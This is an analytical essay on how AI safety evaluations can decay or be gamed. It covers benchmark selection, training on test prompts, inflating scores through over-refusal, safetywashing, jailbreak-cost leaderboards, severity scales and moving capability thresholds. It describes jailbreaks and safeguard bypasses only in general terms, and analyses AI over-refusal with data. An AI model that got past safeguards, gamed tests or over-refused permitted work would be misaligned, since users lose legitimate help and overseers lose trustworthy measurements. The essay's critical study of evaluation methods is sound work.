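Suppose that, among applicants with the same credit score and the same down payment, 80% have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default. The other 20% are about to lose their jobs and have a 30% chance. A lender who will keep the loans interviews everyone and turns away the second group, so 5% of its loans default. A statistician who fits a model to these loans learns that this score and down payment mean a 5% risk. Later the lender starts to sell its loans to investors who see only the score and the down payment, and it stops the interviews. Now

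0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

of the loans default, while the model still predicts 5%.

Rajan and colleagues tested this on securitised loans from 1997 to 2006. Keys and colleagues report that, over roughly the same period, the securitised share of subprime lending, by value, rose from less than 30% in 1995 to more than 80% in 2006. If lenders were relying more on the facts that investors saw, those facts should have explained more of the variation in the interest rates lenders charged. The credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value together explained 3% of that variation in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

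Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was still fairly low, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitisation increased. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, about whom an interview would have revealed most, and smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets. As a check, Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to loans with little documentation from the first part of the 1997 to 2000 period and used it to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000. Its average error was close to zero, so the method does not always underpredict defaults.

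Falling house prices probably don't explain all of the model's error. They make default more likely, since a borrower may be unable to sell the home for enough to repay the loan, but the model also underpredicted defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. In a stricter test, Rajan and colleagues kept updating the model with newer loans and gave it the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known in advance. About half the error remained. Other changes over the period could account for some of that half, because a comparison over time cannot completely isolate the effect of securitisation. But the errors were concentrated where interviews mattered most, so it is hard to attribute all of that half to the economy.

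Rajan and colleagues present their result as a case of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships estimated under one set of rules can fail under another because people change their behaviour. The critique is close to Goodhart's law. The 2015 version of the paper describes a more active form of the problem, in which lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported facts even when unreported facts suggested a weaker borrower.

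A safety benchmark could decay in the same way. Suppose researchers find that chatbots with a 2% violation rate seldom cause harm in real use, while developers are also running their own unpublished checks. If customers look only at the benchmark grade, developers may drop those checks to save money. The 2% rate would still be accurate, but chatbots with that rate would cause more harm than they did at the time of the study.

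### Credit outcomes and AI outcomes

A lender can discover that its model has decayed and recalibrate it by refitting it to recent defaults. Suppose a bank expects 78 of 1,000 loans to default and 101 do. Chance alone would move the count more than about 17 away from 78 only one time in twenty, so within a year the bank has good reason to distrust its model.

Lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, and recalibration may come late. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%, according to Rajan and colleagues. By then, late payments on subprime loans had already risen by half in two years. Recalibration also doesn't identify which borrowers' details were falsified. If the European bank had only raised its estimate of the risk at rating 11, honest borrowers with that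 rating would have paid for the manipulated loans.

Severe harms from AI are much harder to learn from, because they are rare. Suppose each of fifteen chatbots has the same independent chance of contributing to a disaster in a given year. If a year passes without one, that chance could still be as high as 18% per chatbot at the usual 95% confidence level. A rise in each chatbot's yearly risk from 1% to 2% would be very hard to detect, because the probability of a year without a disaster would only fall from 86% to 74%. Evaluators can't reasonably wait for more data, because that would mean waiting for disasters to happen.

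The evidence may also arrive too late or be unusable. A lender can match each default to one loan and to the borrower's details on file. Someone who used a chatbot to plan an attack would probably hide it, and may also have used several other sources. By the time investigators found the connection, the developer might have replaced the chatbot, and the benchmark might have changed.

Milder harms are more like loan defaults, in that they happen often enough to count. If a chatbot answers a million medical questions a month, doctors could review a random sample of real conversations and count the dangerous answers. An evaluator could then check each year whether a 2% violation rate on the benchmark still corresponds to the same rate of dangerous advice, and recalibrate the grades if it doesn't. Developers would have to share real conversations while protecting users' privacy, and the sample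 would reveal little about harms too rare to appear in it.

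## Developers' pressure on graded safety benchmarks

The European bank's log recorded every attempt to get a loan past the cut-off, but outsiders have no such record for AI developers. They usually see one version of a model and the scores its developer chose to publish. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

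A developer can raise its scores on graded safety benchmarks without making a model safer. It can submit whichever version suits the test, train on the test's prompts, make the model refuse more requests, or present a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. The clearest case of a developer doing any of this comes from a popularity leaderboard. For safety benchmarks, most of the evidence shows only that developers could do these things.

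### Choosing what to submit and what to report

Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard, which was not the version people could download. Arena then promised to update its policies to prevent the same confusion from recurring. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Some developers could test several versions in private and publish only the scores they liked, which biased the published scores upwards. Anthropic cites the study when it warns that tests of AI are easy to game.

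The longer the test, the less a developer can gain by luck from trying 27 versions. Suppose all 27 have a true violation rate of 3.5%, the limit is 3%, and each version gets fresh prompts. On a test with 1,000 prompts, at least one version is almost certain to pass. On a test with 12,000, the chance is less than 4%. A longer test doesn't help if the versions really differ in how well they suit it. A version that has learned to refuse the benchmark's style of prompt will still get the best score, however many prompts the evaluator adds.

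A developer could similarly try many versions of a model on AILuminate's practice prompts and enter the best one for the official test. Much of this would be ordinary development, because a version that does better on practice prompts may well be safer. The Arena case shows how selection works, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used it to earn an undeserved safety grade.

Developers also choose which tests to report. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, noted that developers who published safety results tended to use a narrow and idiosyncratic set of benchmarks. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Suppose a developer runs 12 benchmarks on a new model that is as safe as the old one. By chance, the new model will do better on about six of them, and a report that includes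 only those six will seem to show progress on every benchmark.

A company may also have an innocent reason for a narrow selection, such as an interest in the risks its own product creates. Kaiyom and colleagues dealt with the problem by running 24 models on the same five benchmarks. Two years later, much safety testing still took place inside the companies that develop the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

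### Training on prompts the developer has seen

Test questions can get into training even at a company that keeps track of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a correction about ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. Anthropic had first reported training only on the public training puzzles, but it had reshuffled them together with the public test puzzles and trained on a set that included both. The correction also replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with scores on a semi-private set that Anthropic had not used in training.

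The model's exposure to test questions is documented, but the test measures capability rather than safety, and the corrected scores don't depend on puzzles the model had seen. The exposure would count as gaming only if the developer had presented a score inflated by familiar questions as evidence of general ability.

AILuminate's official prompts are hidden, but developers can study the practice half. The draft of its companion test for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a system's safeguards) was more exposed. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, took its harmful requests from the practice set, so a developer who had trained on those prompts would already have covered the requests used in the jailbreaks. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download and reported the results anonymously, so developers had little to gain from a good result.

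MLCommons could check for overfitting by comparing a system's violation rates on the practice and official halves of the prompt set. Suppose a system measures 1.5% on 12,000 practice prompts and 2.9% on 12,000 official ones. The standard error of the difference is about 0.19 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 1.4 points. The system would have learned something specific to the practice prompts, although the comparison couldn't show whether its developer intended this.

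### Refusing more

A benchmark that counts only harmful answers gives full marks to a chatbot that refuses every request. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs each of its 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless version. For example, one adversarial prompt asks for a retelling of a famous 1950 robbery in which the thieves defeat modern security systems, and the harmless version asks only for an account of the robbery. Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response to each adversarial prompt, and a panel of language models answered them.

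Knight and colleagues report two scores from 0 to 100, and lower is better for both. The risk score measures the harmful help the model gives on the adversarial prompts, and the over-refusal score is roughly the percentage of harmless prompts that it refuses.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
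| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Developers have since replaced these models, but the pairs of scores still help to show where a low risk score comes from. Suppose a developer makes a model refuse an extra share *r* of all requests at random. If its risk score was *R* and its over-refusal score *V*, then

new risk score = *R*(1 − *r*)

new over-refusal score = *V* + *r*(100 − *V*)

To match Claude's risk score this way, Gemini would have to refuse 79% of the requests it now answers, which would raise its over-refusal score to about 79. o1 would have to refuse 35%, and its over-refusal score would reach about 38. Claude's over-refusal score is 21.8, well below both figures, so Claude did distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It still refused about one harmless request in five, which a buyer who saw only the risk score would not know.

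A high over-refusal score doesn't prove gaming either, because a developer may sincerely prefer to lose some useful answers for the sake of safety. Anthropic openly made this choice with Claude Fable 5, which is safeguarded partly by classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. It gave them a wider "safety margin" than in earlier models, so they also block some benign cybersecurity work. The wider margin probably stops some real attacks, but it would raise a score based on refusals even if it stopped none.

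In some conversations, refusing to answer does harm. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a chatbot that declines every question about suicide. It could score well on a refusal test but fail to direct a person in crisis to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and rejection of harmless ones. Its guidance for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, also counts both harm and over-refusal as failures.

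An evaluator's method of detecting refusals can create another loophole. Some early benchmarks detected them by searching for phrases such as "sorry". Knight and colleagues point out that a model may refuse in its first paragraph and carry out the request in its second, and such a search would count that response as safe.

Many benchmarks also count every failure equally, however severe it is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 79% of the benchmarks it surveyed reduce safety to pass or fail. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 insulting answers and 20 dangerous ones. If its developer trains it only to stop insulting people, the violation count halves even though all 20 dangerous answers remain.

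### Capability gains presented as safety gains

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the word *safetywashing* for presenting progress in general capability as progress in safety. They combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one score, then checked how closely that score correlated with results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was strong for many of the benchmarks, so a more capable model would look safer on them even if its developer had done no work on safety. For instance, a model can do better on a quiz about common misconceptions by knowing more, without being more honest.

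A reader who knows how a safety score usually rises with capability can allow for that effect. For example, if the score normally rises by one point for every two points of capability, and a new model gains ten points of capability and eight of safety, the capability gain accounts for five of the safety points. The other three need another explanation.

This correlation shows that safetywashing is possible, not that any particular developer has done it. The safety gain can still be real. Anthropic says that a safety evaluation should measure a model's tendency to cause harm, not specific capabilities, but one of its examples of a risky request is a question about the right dose of a drug. A model that knows more pharmacology will answer that question more safely. A developer misleads its customers if it credits such a gain to safety work, or suggests that the model will also handle malicious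 requests better.

Greater capability can raise a model's risk score in *FORTRESS*. The benchmark scores each response on whether it would help an attacker beyond what other sources easily provide, so a weak model may get a low risk score because its help is useless. Knight and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much higher risk score than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a lower over-refusal score. A capability gain presented as a safety gain would have been easy to spot in that comparison because the two scores moved in opposite directions.

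According to Ryan, Anthropic also recommends checking automated graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting test settings so that others can reproduce the results. It advises that measurement specialists and experts on the harm in question design evaluations together. These steps would make many misleading scores easier to detect. But a developer could follow all of them and still try 27 versions and publish the best, unless it also had to disclose how many it had tried.

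### Grades under attack

Even an honest score covers only the conditions of the test. MLCommons tested 39 models with jailbreaks and found that none achieved a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating. Its measure of the drop is the *Resilience Gap*:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without attack − share of safe responses under attack

A model that responds safely to 98% of ordinary prompts and 88% of attacked ones scores ten percentage points lower under attack. A small drop in score can leave a model in the same grade band.

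This result shows that an AILuminate safety grade measures how a model handles fairly direct requests, not how it responds to someone trying to get past its safeguards. MLCommons advises organisations to consider both, and a buyer whose chatbot will face the public also needs to know how the model responds to such attempts. Ryan reports a similar warning from Anthropic about testing with single prompts, since a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

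The drop doesn't show that developers gamed the original grade, because attack prompts are harder by design and a model would probably do worse on them even if its developer had never heard of AILuminate. To show gaming, an evaluator would have to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of familiarity with the benchmark. One way would be to check whether models whose developers had practised on AILuminate also did unusually badly on unfamiliar requests with no attack attached.

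Part of the measured gap may also come from the evaluator. Goel and colleagues use the same evaluator with and without the attack, but its error rates may differ between the two because attacked prompts produce stranger responses. In the earlier example, the evaluator wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses and measured a violation rate of 2.78% for a system whose true rate was 2%. If attacks raised the false alarm rate to 5% without changing the true violation rate, the evaluator would measure 6.7%, which is almost four percentage points higher.

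Developers can also target the gap between a model's safety on ordinary requests and its safety under attack. Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard before release. If the maximum were eight percentage points, a model that goes from 98% safe to 88% under attack would fail, while one that goes from 90% to 85% would pass, although it is less safe in both conditions. A developer could also narrow the gap by making the model less safe on ordinary requests. Goel and colleagues recommend using the safety grades to set objectives as well, which would prevent this.

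### A cut-off inside a headline figure

A score's definition can also contain a threshold that readers may not notice. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a ranking of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

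Under this rule, FAR.AI spent $58 to find an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, and $24 to find one that worked in the cyber domain. Finding an attack on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI chose its rule to exclude attacks that work once by luck. The rule also excludes an attack that works on 74% of requests, while one that works on 76% can set the model's price. If a toolkit tries independent attacks at a cost of *c* each, and a share *u* of them clears the cut-off, then

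expected cost of finding one = *c*/*u*

Suppose each attack costs $1 to try. On model A, one attack in 50 works on more than half the requests, but only one in 5,000 works on more than three quarters. On model B, the figures are one in 500 and one in 1,000.

| Cut-off | Expected cost for model A | Expected cost for model B |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of requests | $50 | $500 |
| More than three quarters | $5,000 | $1,000 |

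Which model looks more secure depends on the cut-off. These numbers are invented, and the real differences between the best and worst models in FAR.AI's ranking are so large that a modest change to the rule might not reverse their order. The order of two closely matched models would be less reliable.

A developer who wanted a better price could concentrate on attacks just above the threshold. If it cut the success rate of every attack that works on 78% of requests to 74%, the ranking would no longer count those attacks, although they would still work almost as often. No evidence suggests that a developer has done this.

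Measurement error near the threshold can also make a model look weaker than it is. If a domain had 20 requests, an attack with a true success rate of 70% would have a 24% chance of working on at least 16 of them and so counting as universal. With 200 requests, the chance of counting as universal would fall to about 5%. Trying thousands of attacks makes lucky results more likely, so FAR.AI would need to retest the successful attacks on new requests to rule out luck.

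FAR.AI describes its ranking as a floor because it tested a representative set of attacks and held some back. It also warns that the headline prices assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead reports the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. In November 2026 it reported 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about chemical weapons. This measure avoids a cut-off at three quarters but fixes the number of attempts at one. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Neon and a 25% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra, so the ratio between the models would fall from about four to less than three.

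### Disputed bands for the severity of a jailbreak

When somebody finds a jailbreak, the developer and the government have to decide how serious it is. They had no agreed scale for judging severity in mid-2026, when the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Amazon researchers had allegedly bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the alleged jailbreak as narrow. Anthropic suspended the model and later made it available again.

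With the model back in use, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score four things and add up the results:

- *capability gain*, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- *breadth*, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
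- *ease of weaponisation*, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- *discoverability*, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even if anyone could find it and use it against many targets. The lowest step of this one component is therefore a threshold for the whole scale. Raters may raise the calculated level but not lower it. This prevents a developer from arguing down a finished rating, but the developer can still argue for a low capability gain score before the level is calculated.

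Capability gain is always relative to something, and the choice of baseline can decide the band. Suppose a jailbroken model finds 40 of the 100 vulnerabilities in a test:

| Baseline | Vulnerabilities the baseline finds | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Public scanning tools | 10 | 30 |
| Last year's best widely available model | 25 | 15 |
| A new rival model | 40 | none, so CJS-0 |

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's level can change when the baseline moves. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the vulnerability at that time would have given attackers something new. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak with the same output would get CJS-0.

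A moving baseline is sensibly meant to direct attention to jailbreaks that add to the danger, but a series of small gains could escape notice. If five successive jailbreaks each let an attacker find three more vulnerabilities than the best existing tools, each may look minor, even though together they let the attacker find 15 more.

It is also unclear what counts as already available. If a rival's safeguards cost $58 to break, a rater could treat everything that rival can do as available to attackers. One company's weak safeguards would then lower the severity rating of another company's jailbreaks. A developer has a reason to favour such a generous baseline, because a low rating makes an urgent response or another suspension less likely.

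In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the draft scores capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three, then combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most, setting both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. The baseline covers existing models and tools, including black-market ones. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft before then.

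The top and bottom of the Forum's capability scale use different reference points. As Tom's Hardware describes it, a three means the jailbroken model performs about as well as the same model without safeguards, while a zero means it offers nothing beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that completely unlocks a weak model could fit both descriptions, so raters will need to know which comparison comes first. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful, but is a matter for ordinary security practices.

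Not every scale uses such a baseline. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives weights of 25% to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to how well the method transfers between subjects and 30% to the quality of the output. In its example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average output quality of 80%. On a scale from 0 to 10, these four parts contribute

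1.5 + 1.05 + 2 + 2.4 = 6.95

The 0DIN score measures how badly the safeguards failed, while Anthropic's draft rates how much the failure helps an attacker. If every answer the jailbreak produced were already in a public library, 0DIN would still score it 6.95 out of 10, but Anthropic's draft would give it CJS-0. A developer who could choose between the two systems after seeing the jailbreak could often choose the milder rating.

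The baseline can be hard to establish, as a dispute over a government test shows. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested four chatbots in spring 2026 and obtained information that it said could help someone plan a violent attack. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over ordinary internet searches. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. Without that comparison, the capability gain is unknown and could be zero.

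## Capability thresholds that developers gain by staying under

A developer whose model stays just below a capability threshold avoids the whole cost of the stronger safeguards it has promised for models that reach it. AI companies make these promises in documents with names such as *responsible scaling policy*, *preparedness framework* and *frontier safety framework*. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

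Painter (2025) describes the usual form of these commitments in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. Painter directs policy at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and advises companies on the documents that set them out. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer must ensure that the model refuses to do so and that nobody can steal the model and train the refusals away. A developer without these protections stops work on more capable models until it has them.

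### How a sentence becomes a test score

No company can test such a threshold directly, because that would mean helping a novice to build a weapon. It has to measure something else, usually in four steps:

1. It picks tasks that stand in for the dangerous capability, such as questions about problems in a laboratory.
2. It chooses a score on those tasks that will count as a warning.
3. It tests a version of the model, with the prompts, tools and extra training that it expects to bring out the model's best work.
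4. Somebody at the company compares the results with the warning score and decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

This leaves the developer with a good deal of discretion:

- It chooses the tests. Answering textbook questions and rescuing a failed experiment take different skills, and a model may have one without the other.
- It decides how much effort to put into elicitation. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. If the warning score is 50%, the result depends on how many attempts the testers allow.
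- It interprets borderline results. A score of 48% on 100 tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 38% to 58%.
- It decides when to test. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. A model can cross a threshold between two tests.
- It can rewrite the threshold, or the promise attached to it.

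Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that elicitation had been weak in some of its tests, which lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the effect was small. Nobody has shown that Anthropic held back effort to get a low score, and a shortage of time would have had the same result.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, work out how weak testing delays an alarm. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. If the tests are equally sensitive along the whole scale, with sensitivity *r*, and the model is already a distance *d* past the threshold, then

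chance that the tests detect the crossing = 1 − *e*^(−*rd*)

| Distance past the threshold | Weak testing (*r* = 0.5) | Strong testing (*r* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 63% |
| 1 | 39% | 86% |
| 2 | 63% | 98% |
| 4 | 86% | above 99.9% |

The estimate falls short of the model's real capability by 1/*r* on average, which is 2 units with weak testing and half a unit with strong testing. Bova and colleagues assume that a test never detects a capability the model lacks, so every test error in their model makes the AI system look safer. Real tests can also give false alarms, but a developer that runs few tests, or prompts its model badly, will mostly underestimate the model's capability, which saves the developer money.

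Painter distinguishes between exploring what a model can do and showing what it can't. To show that a model is below a threshold, testers should give it harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail. METR tried this with AI research tasks that were meant to take human experts eight hours, and the models did about as well as the experts had in their first two hours. Painter concluded in 2025 that testers would soon struggle to devise tasks hard enough to show that a model is below a threshold.

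### The case for fixing thresholds in advance

A company that decides what is too dangerous only after seeing a finished model's results, when it is under pressure to sell the model, can usually find a reason to go ahead. If it sets the threshold years earlier, it doesn't yet know which model will reach it or how much a delay will cost. Publishing the threshold also lets outsiders notice if the company breaks its word.

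Painter adds that people who disagree about how fast AI will progress can accept the same conditional promise, because it imposes no burden if the dangerous capability never arrives. He has also seen these policies lead companies to hire more safety and security staff, because managers realised that missing safeguards could delay the next model. A promise can have this effect even if the company never reaches the threshold.

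The promise can constrain the company when a model comes close to the threshold only if the threshold stays where it was and somebody can tell whether the model has crossed it. That person should not profit from a particular answer. Crossing the threshold must also have consequences that the company cannot easily escape.

### Thresholds that move

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the thresholds that three leading companies had published by July 2026. Those for cyberattacks, in shortened form, were:

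| Company and version | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | names sophisticated, destructive attacks as a danger but leaves the threshold and the safeguards undecided |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | none |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice |
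| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

Anthropic first put off deciding on a cyber threshold and then removed the category. It still tests for cyber capabilities and has safeguards against their misuse, such as classifiers that block some cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5. But the policy doesn't commit it to adding safeguards at any particular level of cyber capability, so it can decide model by model.

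An earlier dispute concerned Anthropic's threshold for autonomy, meaning a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. In 2024 an outside critic argued that Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards at this threshold, while Anthropic treated it as an early-warning line, deliberately set low to leave a margin. The critic accepted that the line might be too low, but thought Anthropic should raise it officially. He did not claim that any model had crossed it. He later withdrew the charge because the policy did not clearly promise what he had thought. The episode shows that a company and its critics can read the same published threshold differently, but it is weak evidence of bad faith.

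Anthropic has revised its policy often. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, but no policy changes concerning cyberattacks.

A company may have good reasons to move a threshold, since a test can measure the wrong thing or a capability can prove less dangerous than feared. But outsiders need an explanation to tell such a correction from backing away from a commitment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI and found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They recommend change logs that give the reason for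 each revision.

### Crossings that nobody can confirm

According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), one reason Anthropic gave for version 3.0 of its safety policy was that some models had come close to a threshold and no one could establish whether they had crossed it. Anthropic's biological tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. This made it difficult to use the thresholds as clear red lines that other companies and governments would also accept.

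The wording of the thresholds adds to the uncertainty. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% for how well it defined the risk it would tolerate, because the companies relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. (The scores compare the frameworks with an ideal that SaferAI itself helped to develop, so another assessor might be more generous.)

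Thresholds can also refer to different things. OpenAI's cyber levels depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add. Anterola and colleagues use a simple formula for harm:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million. A model that raises the success rate to 3% adds $50 million. If the developer gives access only to vetted customers, and this cuts the added harm by four-fifths, the model adds $10 million. The model would therefore exceed a limit of $30 million of added harm if anyone could use it, but not if access were restricted. Restricting access would not change whether the model exceeds a capability threshold.

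An outcome-based threshold is closer to what the public cares about, but it lets the developer count the benefit of safeguards that may not work. Anterola and colleagues call all their inputs illustrative. They anchor the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

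One response to this uncertainty is precautionary classification, in which a company treats a model as over the threshold unless it can show otherwise. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 50% on a set of tasks, and a model solves 45 of 100. The upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate is about 53%, so the company can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold and has to add safeguards. It wouldn't have to if the rule required safeguards only when the company was sure the model had crossed. The precautionary rule therefore gives the company a reason to test more thoroughly, because a score of 45% on 1,000 tasks would lower the limit to about 48% and it could go without the safeguards.

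This precaution doesn't correct for weak elicitation. If careless prompting lowers the score to 30 out of 100, the upper limit is about 38%, and the company can wrongly claim to have ruled out the danger.

OpenAI has classified models as a precaution even when this restricted its own work. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that it treated as High for cyber risk, a precaution it took in February 2026. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reported that in August the company said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and that it paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet its stricter controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had an equivalent level, so OpenAI took on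 a burden that a rival with an equally capable model might have avoided.

These decisions are good evidence against the idea that developers always interpret doubtful results in their own favour. OpenAI may still have gained from them, because a Critical rating is also a sign to customers who defend networks that the model is very capable.

### Judges with an interest in the answer

The company that would have to pay for safeguards usually also decides whether it needs them. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often use private internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that adopts a vague threshold can also put pressure on stricter competitors, because it can release its models sooner and still claim to have a safety policy like everyone else's.

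The frameworks also commit companies to little internal oversight. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve made no provision for internal audits, and only Anthropic's described in detail a role similar to a chief risk officer. The study assessed written commitments, so companies may do more in practice than their frameworks require. The median framework scored 18% across 65 criteria. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods.

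Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy introduced regular risk reports and external review of them. Reviewers must know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. In April 2026 Anthropic empowered its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. A reviewer can criticise a company's interpretation of its tests, but the company still makes the decision.

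### What happens after a crossing

Under Anthropic's original policy, crossing a capability threshold could require a pause in training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outran its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, no longer contains that commitment. According to The Indian Express, under the new policy Anthropic will not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one.

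In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts". If he is right, the thresholds had the distorting effect Campbell warned of. Karnofsky was defending his own decision, but he was well placed to see how staff spent their time.

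People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the new version as a plan rather than a set of commitments. He argues that because Anthropic can change it at any time, outsiders can only trust the company to do what it thinks is right.

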